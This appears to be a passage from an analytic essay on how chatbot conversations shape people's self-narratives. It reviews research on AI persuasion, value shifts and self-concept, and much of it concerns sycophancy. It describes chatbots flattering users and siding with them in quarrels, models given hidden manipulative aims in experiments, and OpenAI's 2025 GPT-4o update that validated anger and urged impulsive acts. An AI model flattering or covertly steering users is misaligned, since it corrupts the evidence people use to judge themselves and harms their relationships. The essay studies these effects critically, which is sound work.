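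Other risks have less to do with accuracy. Commitment, vulnerability and getting through difficult periods are part of what makes a relationship valuable and worth having as part of one's identity. Having stayed with a partner through his illness is part of who someone is in a way that having subscribed to a companion for three years isn't. Companions require no empathy from their users, and Leuenberger fears that people who get used to this will find it harder to be close to other people. The article also lists incoherence between belief and experience, which might arise when someone feels loved by a companion she believes can't love. Users also depend on a company that can change or withdraw the companion, and neither the company nor the companion returns their attachment.

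Stigma is a different kind of problem because it comes from other people. Someone whose closest relationship is with a chatbot may have to hide the relationship or put up with mockery, so others don't acknowledge an important part of her life. If friends mock her to draw her away from the chatbot, she may end up telling her whole story only to the chatbot.

Leuenberger reasons from the design of these products and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. The effects will differ with how people use them. Ma and colleagues mention the risk of unhealthy emotional dependence as well as the sandbox.

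The article's design recommendations include letting users adjust how agreeable a chatbot is. This would help people who want a tougher listener, but those who most need contradiction may be the least likely to ask for it. Chail, for example, is very unlikely to have turned the agreeableness down. The setting would work better if people chose the level in advance, when they were calm, and the chatbot reminded them of their choice when they asked for comfort instead.

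### A self that changes with its company

*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes the self as a process that goes on in dealings with other people, tools and surroundings, and says that preferences and interests form through those dealings. On this account, Dana has no fixed taste for or against office life for a clever system to detect, because what she comes to want depends partly on whom she talks to and what she does next. A bad partner could therefore change what she wants as well as misdescribe it.

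Schiller and colleagues worry about what they call interception, in which AI anticipates a person's initiatives. They consider its effects on what she produces, the situation she acts in, and her relation to herself. She may get a fluent text without having made the many small choices that would have made it hers. An assistant may arrange her day so smoothly that she sees fewer of the steps. Her relation to herself matters most for self-narratives, because an AI that predicts or provokes her desires helps form them.

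Suppose Dana's assistant has a note that she gives up easily. When an email announces another job vacancy, the assistant drafts a polite message saying that she won't be applying this time. She is tired, and she sends it. The assistant's prediction was correct, but only because it drafted the refusal before she had decided. Psychologists have found that behaviour can create preferences as well as reveal them, so Dana may conclude that she didn't want the job.

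According to Schiller and colleagues, such systems could develop in two directions. They might keep feeding people's existing preferences back to them until people find it hard to notice that they want something different, an outcome the researchers call the "essentialist self 2.0". Or they might exploit the fact that people change, and keep offering them new things to want. A company that profits from attention may do best with a mixture of both. Schiller and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate, and note that research on how companions affect people's relation to themselves is still limited.

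Drawing on Sartre, Schiller and colleagues also argue that people learn to see themselves as agents partly by being seen from outside. A human friend has her own history and interests, and sees Dana from that position. A chatbot has no such position and adapts to its user, so its replies seem to come from inside the user's own perspective. Schiller and colleagues argue that even shame helps people see themselves as agents, though they acknowledge that it can be debilitating. Many people confide in chatbots because shame has already stopped them from telling anyone else, and for them a listener who doesn't judge may be the only way to start talking about it.

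### Whether a chatbot can be a partner at all

Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that chatbots really do converse. If so, they can't be ruled out as partners on the ground that they don't. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a computer that multiplies two numbers really multiplies them. Denis thinks conversation is like multiplication in this respect, so an exchange of objections and revised answers is a real conversation even if one side understands nothing. But Denis denies that the chatbot is accountable for what it says. It can produce an apology without remorse, or the words of a promise without taking on an obligation.

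That is enough for a chatbot to contribute to a self-narrative. In Denis's example, an adolescent describes trouble with relationships, and the chatbot rephrases it, suggests names for the emotions and offers an interpretation. This can change how the adolescent sees the trouble, even though the chatbot feels no concern. It can also entrench a false picture if the interpretation is unfounded or the chatbot never disagrees. The question is therefore whether the chatbot can be a good partner, which depends on whether it has access to the person's life, has a stake in it and is answerable.

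Users can give a chatbot some access to their past by sharing digital records. The philosopher Anna Bortolan suggests that such records can help people during depression, when they can't remember ever having felt otherwise. A mood diary, for example, might show that earlier episodes lifted after a few weeks. A chatbot that could consult Dana's training log could take the half-marathon into account even on an evening when she didn't mention it, though the log wouldn't include what her friend saw at kilometre eighteen. But Osler notes that years of sad diaries may also make it harder for someone to begin a happier story.

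A stake in the person's life is less clearly an advantage. Therapists and strangers on trains often help because they want nothing from the outcome, while Dana's brother, who would miss her, has a reason to talk her out of leaving town. But a stake does give someone a reason to care whether the story will be true next year. If Dana resigns on a friend's bad advice, the friend will hear that she is struggling to pay rent and may lend her money. The chatbot is unaffected, and nothing makes it follow up.

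A chatbot can be a partner in telling someone's story, but its most serious shortcoming is that it isn't answerable for getting the story wrong. If a friend misleads Dana, she can demand an explanation, and the friend can apologise and behave differently. Lange (2026) argues that this kind of repair is structurally unavailable with AI, because the agent that acted is not the entity the user talks to. Dana can complain to the provider, but the provider has never discussed her evening course with her.

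Human partners fall short as well, and some are much worse than a chatbot. Susan's boyfriend fell short even though he had access to her life and a stake in it. Byrne points out that people sometimes accept a damaging account of themselves because they would lose a relationship by rejecting it, as when a woman lets someone close to her say that she invited an assault. Disagreeing with an ordinary chatbot carries no such risk. Loneliness is another reason to take chatbots seriously. Osler, following work on Hannah Arendt, describes loneliness as partly the loss of people who confirm that one is a particular person with projects and values, and thinks a chatbot might restore some of that confirmation.

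A chatbot may well be the better listener for people whose families mock them or whose partners twist what they say. It may let them put an experience into words for the first time, before they risk telling a person. This advantage shrinks if the chatbot repeats the prejudices they were trying to escape, and it disappears if a companion app gives them a new relationship they are afraid to lose.

### How the replies treat Dana as a storyteller

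On this view, Reply C is the worst of the three because it attacks her other partners. The chatbot claims to understand her better than her colleagues do, and so asks for the authority that Byrne's patient gives to a witness, though it has witnessed nothing. This isn't gaslighting, because it flatters her judgement and doesn't make her doubt that or her memory, but it does leave her with less to base her judgement on.

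Reply B railroads her. From four words it picks out the evening's disappointment, attributes it to a temperament, and makes that temperament sound attractive. Osler draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that a pleasant feeling of clarity can make people stop inquiring before they have understood anything. "You're a free spirit" may well produce that feeling. It also does poorly on Schechtman's articulation constraint, because if someone asked Dana why she left the course but kept training for the race, the phrase wouldn't help her explain. A single reply like this constrains her only loosely, and she may laugh at it, but the constraint becomes tight if the chatbot saves the phrase and uses it to interpret her next forty evenings. The same reply would therefore be worse coming from C's product if that product kept repeating whatever kept her typing.

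Reply A leaves the selecting, connecting and colouring mostly to Dana. It does suggest a form for the story, something like a tally of things finished and abandoned, and an Episodic person might reasonably say she doesn't want a verdict on her whole character. The reply also depends entirely on what Dana remembers to mention. A better version would ask who else was there, since her friend would bring up the race even if Dana forgot to.

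## How much a conversation with a chatbot changes beliefs and self-descriptions

All four accounts assume that a chatbot's replies can change how Dana sees herself. If she forgets reply C by the next morning, sending it was still shabby, but it won't affect whether she applies for the next job. Experimenters can measure how much people change and how long the change lasts, but they have measured political opinions far more often than self-descriptions.

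### Political and everyday beliefs

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 Costello and a larger team reported that language models can also persuade people to believe them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive by having 76,977 UK adults rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Some participants then talked, for nine minutes on average, to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position, while a control group did not. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points relative to the control group. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, talking to the model was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had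 written. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Giving the models personal information about the listener increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Telling them to provide facts and evidence made a larger difference. Models with those instructions moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than either. Training also mattered, since the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by less than 9 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

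These results may not carry over to self-descriptions. GPT-4o could produce more than 25 checkable claims in one conversation about politics, but it doesn't have that many facts about Dana, and she knows far more about her own life than most voters know about trade policy. However, she can't look up whether she is a free spirit, which could make her easier to persuade on that point.

Average changes were smaller when people asked for everyday advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 adults in the US and UK chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as making users dependent on it, some had a hidden benevolent aim, and some had no hidden aim. Across all versions, participants' belief in a related statement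 moved by an average of 3.3 points out of 100. The median change was close to zero, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, and some people moved a long way in each direction. Some of this variation probably came from people placing the rating slider a little differently the second time.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

Moral judgements are closer to a person's sense of who she is than opinions about investing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half of these conversations they discussed the act, and the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings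 above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other half they discussed a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

| Acts | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated above 5, then discussed | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Rated below 5, then discussed | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Not discussed | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and may have grown. The study's design makes this hard to establish, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. For example, someone in a stern mood might give an act an 8 when they would give it a 7 on most other days.

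The researchers checked for this by looking separately at acts that participants had rated highly but not discussed. Ratings of those acts held steady just after the chat, which suggests that the immediate shift was real. Over the next two weeks they fell significantly, while ratings of the discussed acts barely changed, so the gap the chatbot had opened narrowed. Part of the chatbot's effect may have worn off while ordinary drift kept the ratings of discussed acts low.

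Thinking about the act may also have made a difference. People who spend five minutes considering a manager's possible motives may become less certain that he did something terrible, whoever asks the questions. A control conversation about cats doesn't rule this out. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the act without taking sides, or one that tried to make harsh judges harsher.

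The chatbot had a weak and inconsistent influence on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers. People can change a rating without changing what they think should be done. Similarly, Dana might rate herself as more free-spirited on a questionnaire and still go to work as usual.

### Measuring how far a person is from a chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether people describe themselves as more like a chatbot after talking to it. The study measured self-concept, not self-narrative.

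In one study, 92 American adults rated themselves on 20 traits, such as cheerful, loyal and stingy, using sliders from 0 to 100%. Each participant then chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. Half, chosen at random, discussed personal topics, such as an accomplishment they were proud of. The others discussed things like why cats are so popular on the internet. Everyone then rated themselves again.

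The researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers to get a profile of the chatbot. It is debatable whether a language model has a personality, but the profile closely matched participants' average ratings of the chatbot they had talked to, so it seems to capture the impression the chatbot made.

The researchers then calculated each person's distance from the chatbot. For each trait, they took the difference between the two ratings, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and added up the results (statisticians call this the Manhattan distance). Here is the calculation for three traits, using GPT-4o's actual ratings, rounded, and invented ones for Dana:

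| Trait | GPT-4o | Dana before | Difference | Dana after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Outgoing | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Stingy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **Distance** | | | **0.70** | | **0.62** |

Dana's distance from the chatbot falls by 0.08, so she counts as having moved towards it, even though she now considers herself slightly less outgoing, which makes her less like it on that trait.

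With 20 traits, the distance can range from 0 to 20. Among people who discussed personal topics, it fell from 4.188 to 3.832, or about 1.8 points per trait on a 100-point slider. On average, these participants went from about 21 points away from the chatbot on each trait to about 19.

Among those who discussed other topics, the distance fell from 4.545 to 4.384, or 0.8 points per trait, which wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant, but only about one point per trait.

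Even without any influence, people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. Across both groups, participants' self-ratings changed by about 8 points per trait in either direction, and the net movement towards the chatbot was a little over 1 point.

Participants who talked for longer moved further towards the chatbot. This doesn't show that the length of the conversation caused the movement. Participants could stop whenever they liked after the first few minutes, so those who liked the chatbot may have both talked longer and changed more.

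The chatbot didn't achieve this by telling people what they were like, since only 13 of 1,919 turns of conversation mentioned any of the 20 traits. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the effect of a direct verdict such as reply B. But Li and colleagues mention earlier studies in which positive feedback from an AI improved people's self-concept and criticism from an AI tool that assesses faces made it worse.

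### Becoming more like the chatbot, or just feeling better

GPT-4o rated itself high on all 12 good traits and low on all 8 bad ones. People who think slightly better of themselves after a conversation will therefore usually rate themselves more like the chatbot, whether or not its personality influenced them.

The averages for individual traits fit this explanation quite well. Participants rated themselves lower on all eight bad traits after the chat. Their average for "cranky", for example, fell by about 6 points, while their average for "enthusiastic" rose by about 5.

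The two explanations make different predictions only for traits on which participants already rated themselves more favourably than GPT-4o rated itself, which was clearly the case for just four. Ratings on these traits should have fallen if participants were becoming more like the chatbot, and risen if they were simply feeling better about themselves. They fell for "loyal" and "affectionate" and rose for "generous" and "organized", but all four changes were 2 points or less, so they don't settle the matter. A chatbot that came across as grumpy and disorganised would provide a much better test, because a better mood couldn't explain why people who talked to it began to describe themselves as grumpy.

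The comparison between topics doesn't rule out mood either. The personal topics included participants' most treasured memory and what they were most grateful for, and writing about these in a diary might have made people just as generous to themselves.

A human conversation partner might have had the same effect, or a bigger one. Welker and colleagues found in 2024 that people's views of themselves converge during enjoyable conversations with each other. Li and colleagues modelled their experiment on that study but didn't include a group that talked to a person, so we can't tell from their results whether a chatbot would influence Dana more than a cheerful stranger would.

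The researchers also report that participants became more like one another. Among the 46 people who had discussed personal topics, the average distance between two people fell from 5.319 to 5.065 across all 1,035 possible pairs. The researchers tested these pairs as if they were independent, but each person belongs to 45 of them, so one unusual participant moving towards the average can shrink dozens of distances at once. The test therefore makes the result look much more certain than it is.

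Whether chatbots make people more alike is still worth studying, because millions of people talk to the same model, far more than a cheerful friend could influence. But this experiment is too small to show that chatbots have this effect.

### Values after talking to a chatbot that recommends nothing

The chatbot in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) behaved much more like reply A. In the study, 200 American adults each read three real dilemmas that people had posted online, one at a time, and wrote advice to the person facing each one. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live.

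For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot was told to act as a "thinking partner" and not to argue for any values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma, and its instructions named no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

After writing each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated how similar they were to each person, from 1 to 6. The researchers averaged the ratings for personal values, which serve a person's own interests (such as independence and achievement), and subtracted the average for social values, which concern relations with others (such as security and care). A participant who averages 4.0 on personal values and 4.4 on social values scores −0.4, which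 is close to where participants started.

People who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values. Compared with people who read the text, their scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The researchers divided each rise by the standard deviation of the starting scores, 0.84, which gave effect sizes between 0.37 and 0.51. The chats therefore moved people by about a third to a half of the typical spread between participants. Most of the change came from values to do with achievement and power, and participants didn't report caring much less about others.

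The effect had largely disappeared after the third dilemma, when the groups differed from the readers by less than 0.1 points. Roughly a third of this narrowing occurred because the readers had also drifted towards personal values. Working through several such dilemmas may push anyone in that direction.

The experiment doesn't show what caused the shift. Participants who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read, and they had to put their thoughts into words, so extra effort could partly explain it. Rahman and colleagues point out that commercial models tend to express values common in wealthy Western countries, which could explain why three companies' products moved people the same way. Participants' advice echoed their own chatbot's words and ideas, but the amount of echoing didn't explain how far their values shifted.

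Participants also didn't become more alike in which values they put first or in the advice they wrote. A group can shift in the same direction without its members becoming more alike.

For Dana, this suggests that reply A may not be neutral even though it leaves the conclusion to her, because the chatbot still chooses which questions to ask. Even a brief influence can matter a great deal if it is strongest while a person is making up her mind. If Dana were choosing between a promotion and her brother's wish that she stay in town, a talk with a thinking partner might make the promotion seem more important for half an hour, which is long enough for her to accept it by email.

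### Four weeks of talking about one's troubles

In the experiments described so far, people chatted with the AI on a single day. Fan and Liu's *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models* followed 16 adults in China with mild or moderate emotional distress, who talked to Baidu's Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks about whatever was troubling them. This study comes closest to examining self-narratives, because the researchers read the conversations and diaries as well as giving people questionnaires.

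Participants gradually took up the chatbot's language. The overlap between their words and the chatbot's rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth, and they referred back to its earlier remarks more often. Some also took up its interpretations, such as seeing a conflict at work as a chance to practise being assertive. Scores on a scale of how well people make sense of difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4.

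The study had no control group, so we don't know how much of this was due to Ernie Bot. People often volunteer for such studies when they feel bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Word overlap alone doesn't show that participants adopted the chatbot's vocabulary, because chatbots also adopt their users' vocabulary. One participant thought that "just typing about my worries" each week had forced her or him to organise them, which a diary could also do. Fan and Liu date the final questionnaire to week 4 in one place and week 6 in another, so it isn't clear whether the improvement outlasted the conversations.

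The study shows what a change in a self-narrative might look like and why questionnaires could miss it. Someone who stops describing a quarrel with her boss as a humiliation and starts calling it practice has changed how she connects the event to the rest of her life, but she may give exactly the same ratings for "confident" and "cranky" as before.

A chatbot might also change what people remember. Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-edited images and videos can implant false memories. A chatbot's question is a different kind of suggestion from a doctored photograph, but the possibility matters because the stories people tell about themselves depend on remembered facts. If a chatbot asked Dana how she felt when her manager ignored her, and she came to remember being ignored when she hadn't been, she would have a new grievance to explain and could reach the wrong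 conclusion even if she reasoned carefully.

### Size, duration and direction

Chatbots that were trying to change political opinions produced the largest and best-measured effects. The best-controlled experiments on how people describe themselves found modest effects at most, but their chatbots weren't trying to change anything. None of these experiments had a chatbot argue at length that a person has a particular character, as C's product might. They therefore don't show whether such a chatbot could exceed the 1.8 points per trait that Li and colleagues found, or whether it would match the 12 points achieved in politics.

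The best evidence for lasting effects concerns beliefs about the world. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported a lasting drop in conspiracy beliefs, whereas most of the effect on political opinions had disappeared after a month. Li and colleagues didn't follow up with their participants, and they regard the changes they found as short-term. They also suggest that small changes might build up over many conversations.

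Changes can't simply add up, though. If every chat moved people 1.8 points closer to GPT-4o, someone who started 21 points away would match it after about a dozen. Many participants had presumably used ChatGPT before, yet they still began far from its profile. People probably drift back towards their earlier self-descriptions between conversations, as colleagues, relatives and their own behaviour remind them what they are like. Someone who talks to few people besides a chatbot would have fewer of these reminders, but none of these experiments studied people like that.

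Lasting effects may also depend on what people do before a change wears off. Participants in these experiments filled in a form and went back to their lives, whereas Dana might skip her next application. Even if the chatbot's influence on her self-rating disappeared within an hour, she would still have to explain another missed opportunity.

Chatbots instructed to persuade people mostly moved them in the intended direction. Chatbots without such instructions moved people towards a kinder view of themselves, a more hopeful way of talking or more concern with their own success. Reply B would push Dana in much the same direction. This pattern comes from three small or medium-sized studies, and better mood or extra thinking time could explain much of it.

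### Why a change doesn't by itself show manipulation

Suppose Dana rates her persistence at 30 out of 100, talks to a chatbot, and then rates it at 50. She may have remembered the half-marathon because reply A asked what she had finished. Or the chatbot may have told her, with no evidence, that she had extraordinary willpower. The questionnaire gives the same result in both cases, but only the second conversation looks like manipulation. If reply C made her laugh and close the app, her rating wouldn't change, but that wouldn't make the reply any more honest.

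Shen and colleagues found something similar when they ran their 1,035 conversations through several existing automated methods for detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion, and compared the results with how much people's beliefs had changed. Only a general rating of how persuasive a conversation was helped predict the size of the change, and the relationship was weak. The detectors may be poor, but good ones might well fail too, because a clumsy attempt at manipulation may have no effect and a sound argument can change someone's mind without any manipulation.

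A large change can even be a good sign. According to Shen and colleagues, Hewitt and others found that language models shifted Americans' policy views in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue at length. If people would have moved that way after a careful discussion, the change alone is no reason to suspect manipulation, though it doesn't prove that the chatbot reasoned with them fairly.

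What else an experimenter needs to measure depends on which account of manipulation she accepts. If manipulation means bypassing people's reasoning, she has to examine what the chatbot said. Fact-checking its claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, is a start, since a 10-point change based on false claims is worse than the same change based on true ones. If manipulation depends on the provider's aims, she needs to know how the company chose the chatbot's replies. If it depends on whether the partnership is honest, she should find out whether people can still tell their story in other ways.

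The endorsement view suggests an easy experiment. Shen and colleagues told participants about the chatbot's hidden aim after they had given their final ratings. Asking for another rating after that would have shown which changes people still endorsed once they knew about the aim. Researchers could do the same with reply B by telling people that the chatbot based its verdict on four words, then asking them to describe themselves again.

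## Whether agreement and flattery amount to manipulation

A sycophantic chatbot has no position to push, unlike the chatbots in the political experiments, which pushed people towards positions the experimenters had chosen. Suppose Dana writes, a week after the promotion, that the colleague who got the job only did so by charming their manager, and that she has been ignoring the colleague's friendly messages. The chatbot answers that this is completely understandable and that she is right to protect herself. Dana already believed her story before she opened the app, and the reply only makes her surer of it. If manipulation means steering someone, it is hard to say what the chatbot has steered her towards.

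Agreement and flattery don't always go together. A chatbot that agreed with "I always give up" would confirm a harsh and inaccurate description. Reply B, the free-spirit verdict, contradicts what Dana wrote and flatters her. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "social sycophancy" to mean excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. In one of its examples, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model disagrees but takes the user's side, answering "You did what's right for you".

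### Confirmation that carries little information

Other people's reactions help someone judge herself only if they would change if the facts were different, and a flatterer would mostly react the same way regardless.

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that she is treating her colleague fairly. She assumes that the chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time if she were being fair and 20% of the time if she weren't, so its agreement should raise her confidence to 80%. But if it actually agrees with 95% of users who are being fair and 85% of those who aren't, its agreement should raise her confidence only to about 53%. Dana would then be overestimating its agreement as evidence, even if the chatbot had said nothing false about her colleague. Critics of sycophancy think that a product that benefits from this mistake corrupts the evidence people use to judge themselves.

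Making chatbots truthful wouldn't fully solve the problem. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and an ideal reasoner, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A chatbot that stated only facts could still make her confident of something false by choosing only facts that supported what she already suspected. Warning the simulated users about sycophancy didn't remove the effect. The simulation shows that careful reasoning doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't show how often real people are misled this way.

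In response to the point about steering, critics also argue that someone can influence a person by keeping her where she is. A courtier who tells the king every morning that the war is going well may have no policy of his own, but without him the king might have made peace. Dana might likewise have felt ashamed by Thursday and written back if she had been left alone.

### Users who lead, and users who need support

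The opposing view is that the user directs the conversation. Dana chose what to tell the chatbot and left out her colleague's side of the story. Osler worries that users have too much control over such conversations, which seems to be the opposite of being manipulated. If Dana confided only in friends who always agreed with her, most people would say she was deceiving herself, not that her friends were manipulating her.

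People also often need affirmation. Suppose a woman who has just left a violent partner asks whether she overreacted. A plain "no" is both accurate and kind, and a chatbot that insisted on considering his point of view might repeat what he used to do to her. In a letter to *Science* about Cheng and colleagues' paper, Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, writes that making chatbots less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and less usable (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

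Support is hard to distinguish from sycophancy by reading replies alone. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues complain in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers call replies sycophantic without studying how people perceive them.

A chatbot can, however, sympathise with how Dana feels without endorsing her account of what happened. It can say that being passed over hurts without knowing anything about her colleague, but it needs to know something about the colleague before it says that Dana is right to ignore her. The argument that people need support is therefore a good reason for a chatbot to sympathise, but a weak reason for it to judge people it has never heard from.

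### How training on approval produces flattery

A model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it if users' approval is part of what its training rewards. Suppose that 55 out of 100 users prefer a reply that takes their side in a quarrel and 45 prefer one that asks about the other person. If a developer trained only on those preferences, the model might end up taking the user's side almost always, rather than 55% of the time, because training would keep pushing it towards the reply that scored better on average. Users' clicks wouldn't correct this, because people can easily tell whether a reply pleased them but not whether it was fair to somebody else. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Meng, describes sycophancy as "a predictable by-product" of training on what users prefer.

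Other reward signals can hold this tendency back, but they failed to do so at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April. According to OpenAI, as well as flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

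Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, which was the model's main fault. The user trial was a poor substitute because it measured how much people liked the model, and sycophancy can make people like a model more. OpenAI relied on the good results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

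In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release. It also acknowledged that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, although many people had begun using ChatGPT for it. Outsiders can't check most of the company's account, but it would have little reason to invent its admission that it overrode its testers.

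### What taking someone's side does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

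The 47% covers only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model did this for just over a fifth of the harmful actions, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of them, though it may have helped with others without comment. The Reddit figure is hard to interpret because every poster in the set was in the wrong. Any mistake a model made therefore counted as siding with the user, and a model that answered at random would have scored about 50%. The comparison with human advice is better evidence of a bias towards users.

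The rates are also out of date. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers tested the models between March and August 2025. Those models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which several newer generations have since replaced. The problem hasn't disappeared, since the career-reflection chatbot that Nepal and colleagues described in 2026 kept praising people against its instructions. But we can't estimate the current rate for chatbots in general from one chatbot doing one job.

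To test the effects on people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half of them got a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the others got one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

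Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table gives the average difference between the two groups on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | How much more "in the right" the flattered group felt | How much less willing they were to repair things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
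| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those whose adviser had disagreed with them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had taken their side. This may be partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

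The flattered participants rated their advisers' replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the advisers more. In two of the experiments, they were also 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Many called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment with labels, people trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. The people who considered the adviser most objective were the most affected.

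These experiments are well designed, and their effects are much larger than the changes in self-description in the studies by Li and Rahman. But one adviser supported people and the other condemned them, so the gap of 1.04 points could mean that flattery made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them more contrite, or some of both. Cheng and colleagues also tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. Nobody knew who had really been at fault in the live chats, so the chatbot that blamed people may have misled some who had been treated badly.

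### What people would otherwise have done

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, Tappin, who also worked on the political persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, accepts these results but questions whether they show harm. Tappin points out that this depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Medical researchers likewise compare a new drug with the existing treatment, because a drug that beats a placebo may be no better than what patients already take. Few people troubled by a quarrel would otherwise consult an AI instructed to condemn them, or a forum of strangers. They would probably talk to a partner or friend, or brood on it alone. Friends may well be less critical than the condemning AI, and some may be even more sycophantic than the chatbot that flatters its users.

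Tappin illustrates this with research on loneliness. In one experiment, people who talked to GPT-3 for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards, while people who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. But talking to an anonymous stranger online helped about as much as talking to GPT-3, and the experiment didn't compare either with an evening with friends. Tappin adds that chatbots may also change the alternatives, since the friend Dana would have rung might be busy talking to a chatbot.

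Cheng and colleagues answered a similar objection from Meng, who pointed out that people flatter each other too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, they argue that no single human comparison is right, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors, assistants and neutral outsiders, often all at once. Because users often expect a chatbot to be neutral, they compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict. A second comparison, with paid online workers, gave similar results. They agree that nobody yet knows how chatbots compare with close friends.

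Tappin is right that the experiments can't show whether Dana would be better off without the app. If she would otherwise have spent the evening with a friend who despises the colleague, the chatbot may have made no difference. But she can discount a loyal friend's agreement, as she can her brother's advice, whereas she has no reason to discount the replies of a chatbot she thinks is objective. The experiment with labels suggests that flattery works best on people who think the chatbot is objective.

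The objection also leaves largely open whether sycophancy is manipulation. A swindler isn't innocent just because his victim would otherwise have met a worse one. The alternatives affect how much harm sycophancy does, but they have little bearing on whether a reply is honest with Dana.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

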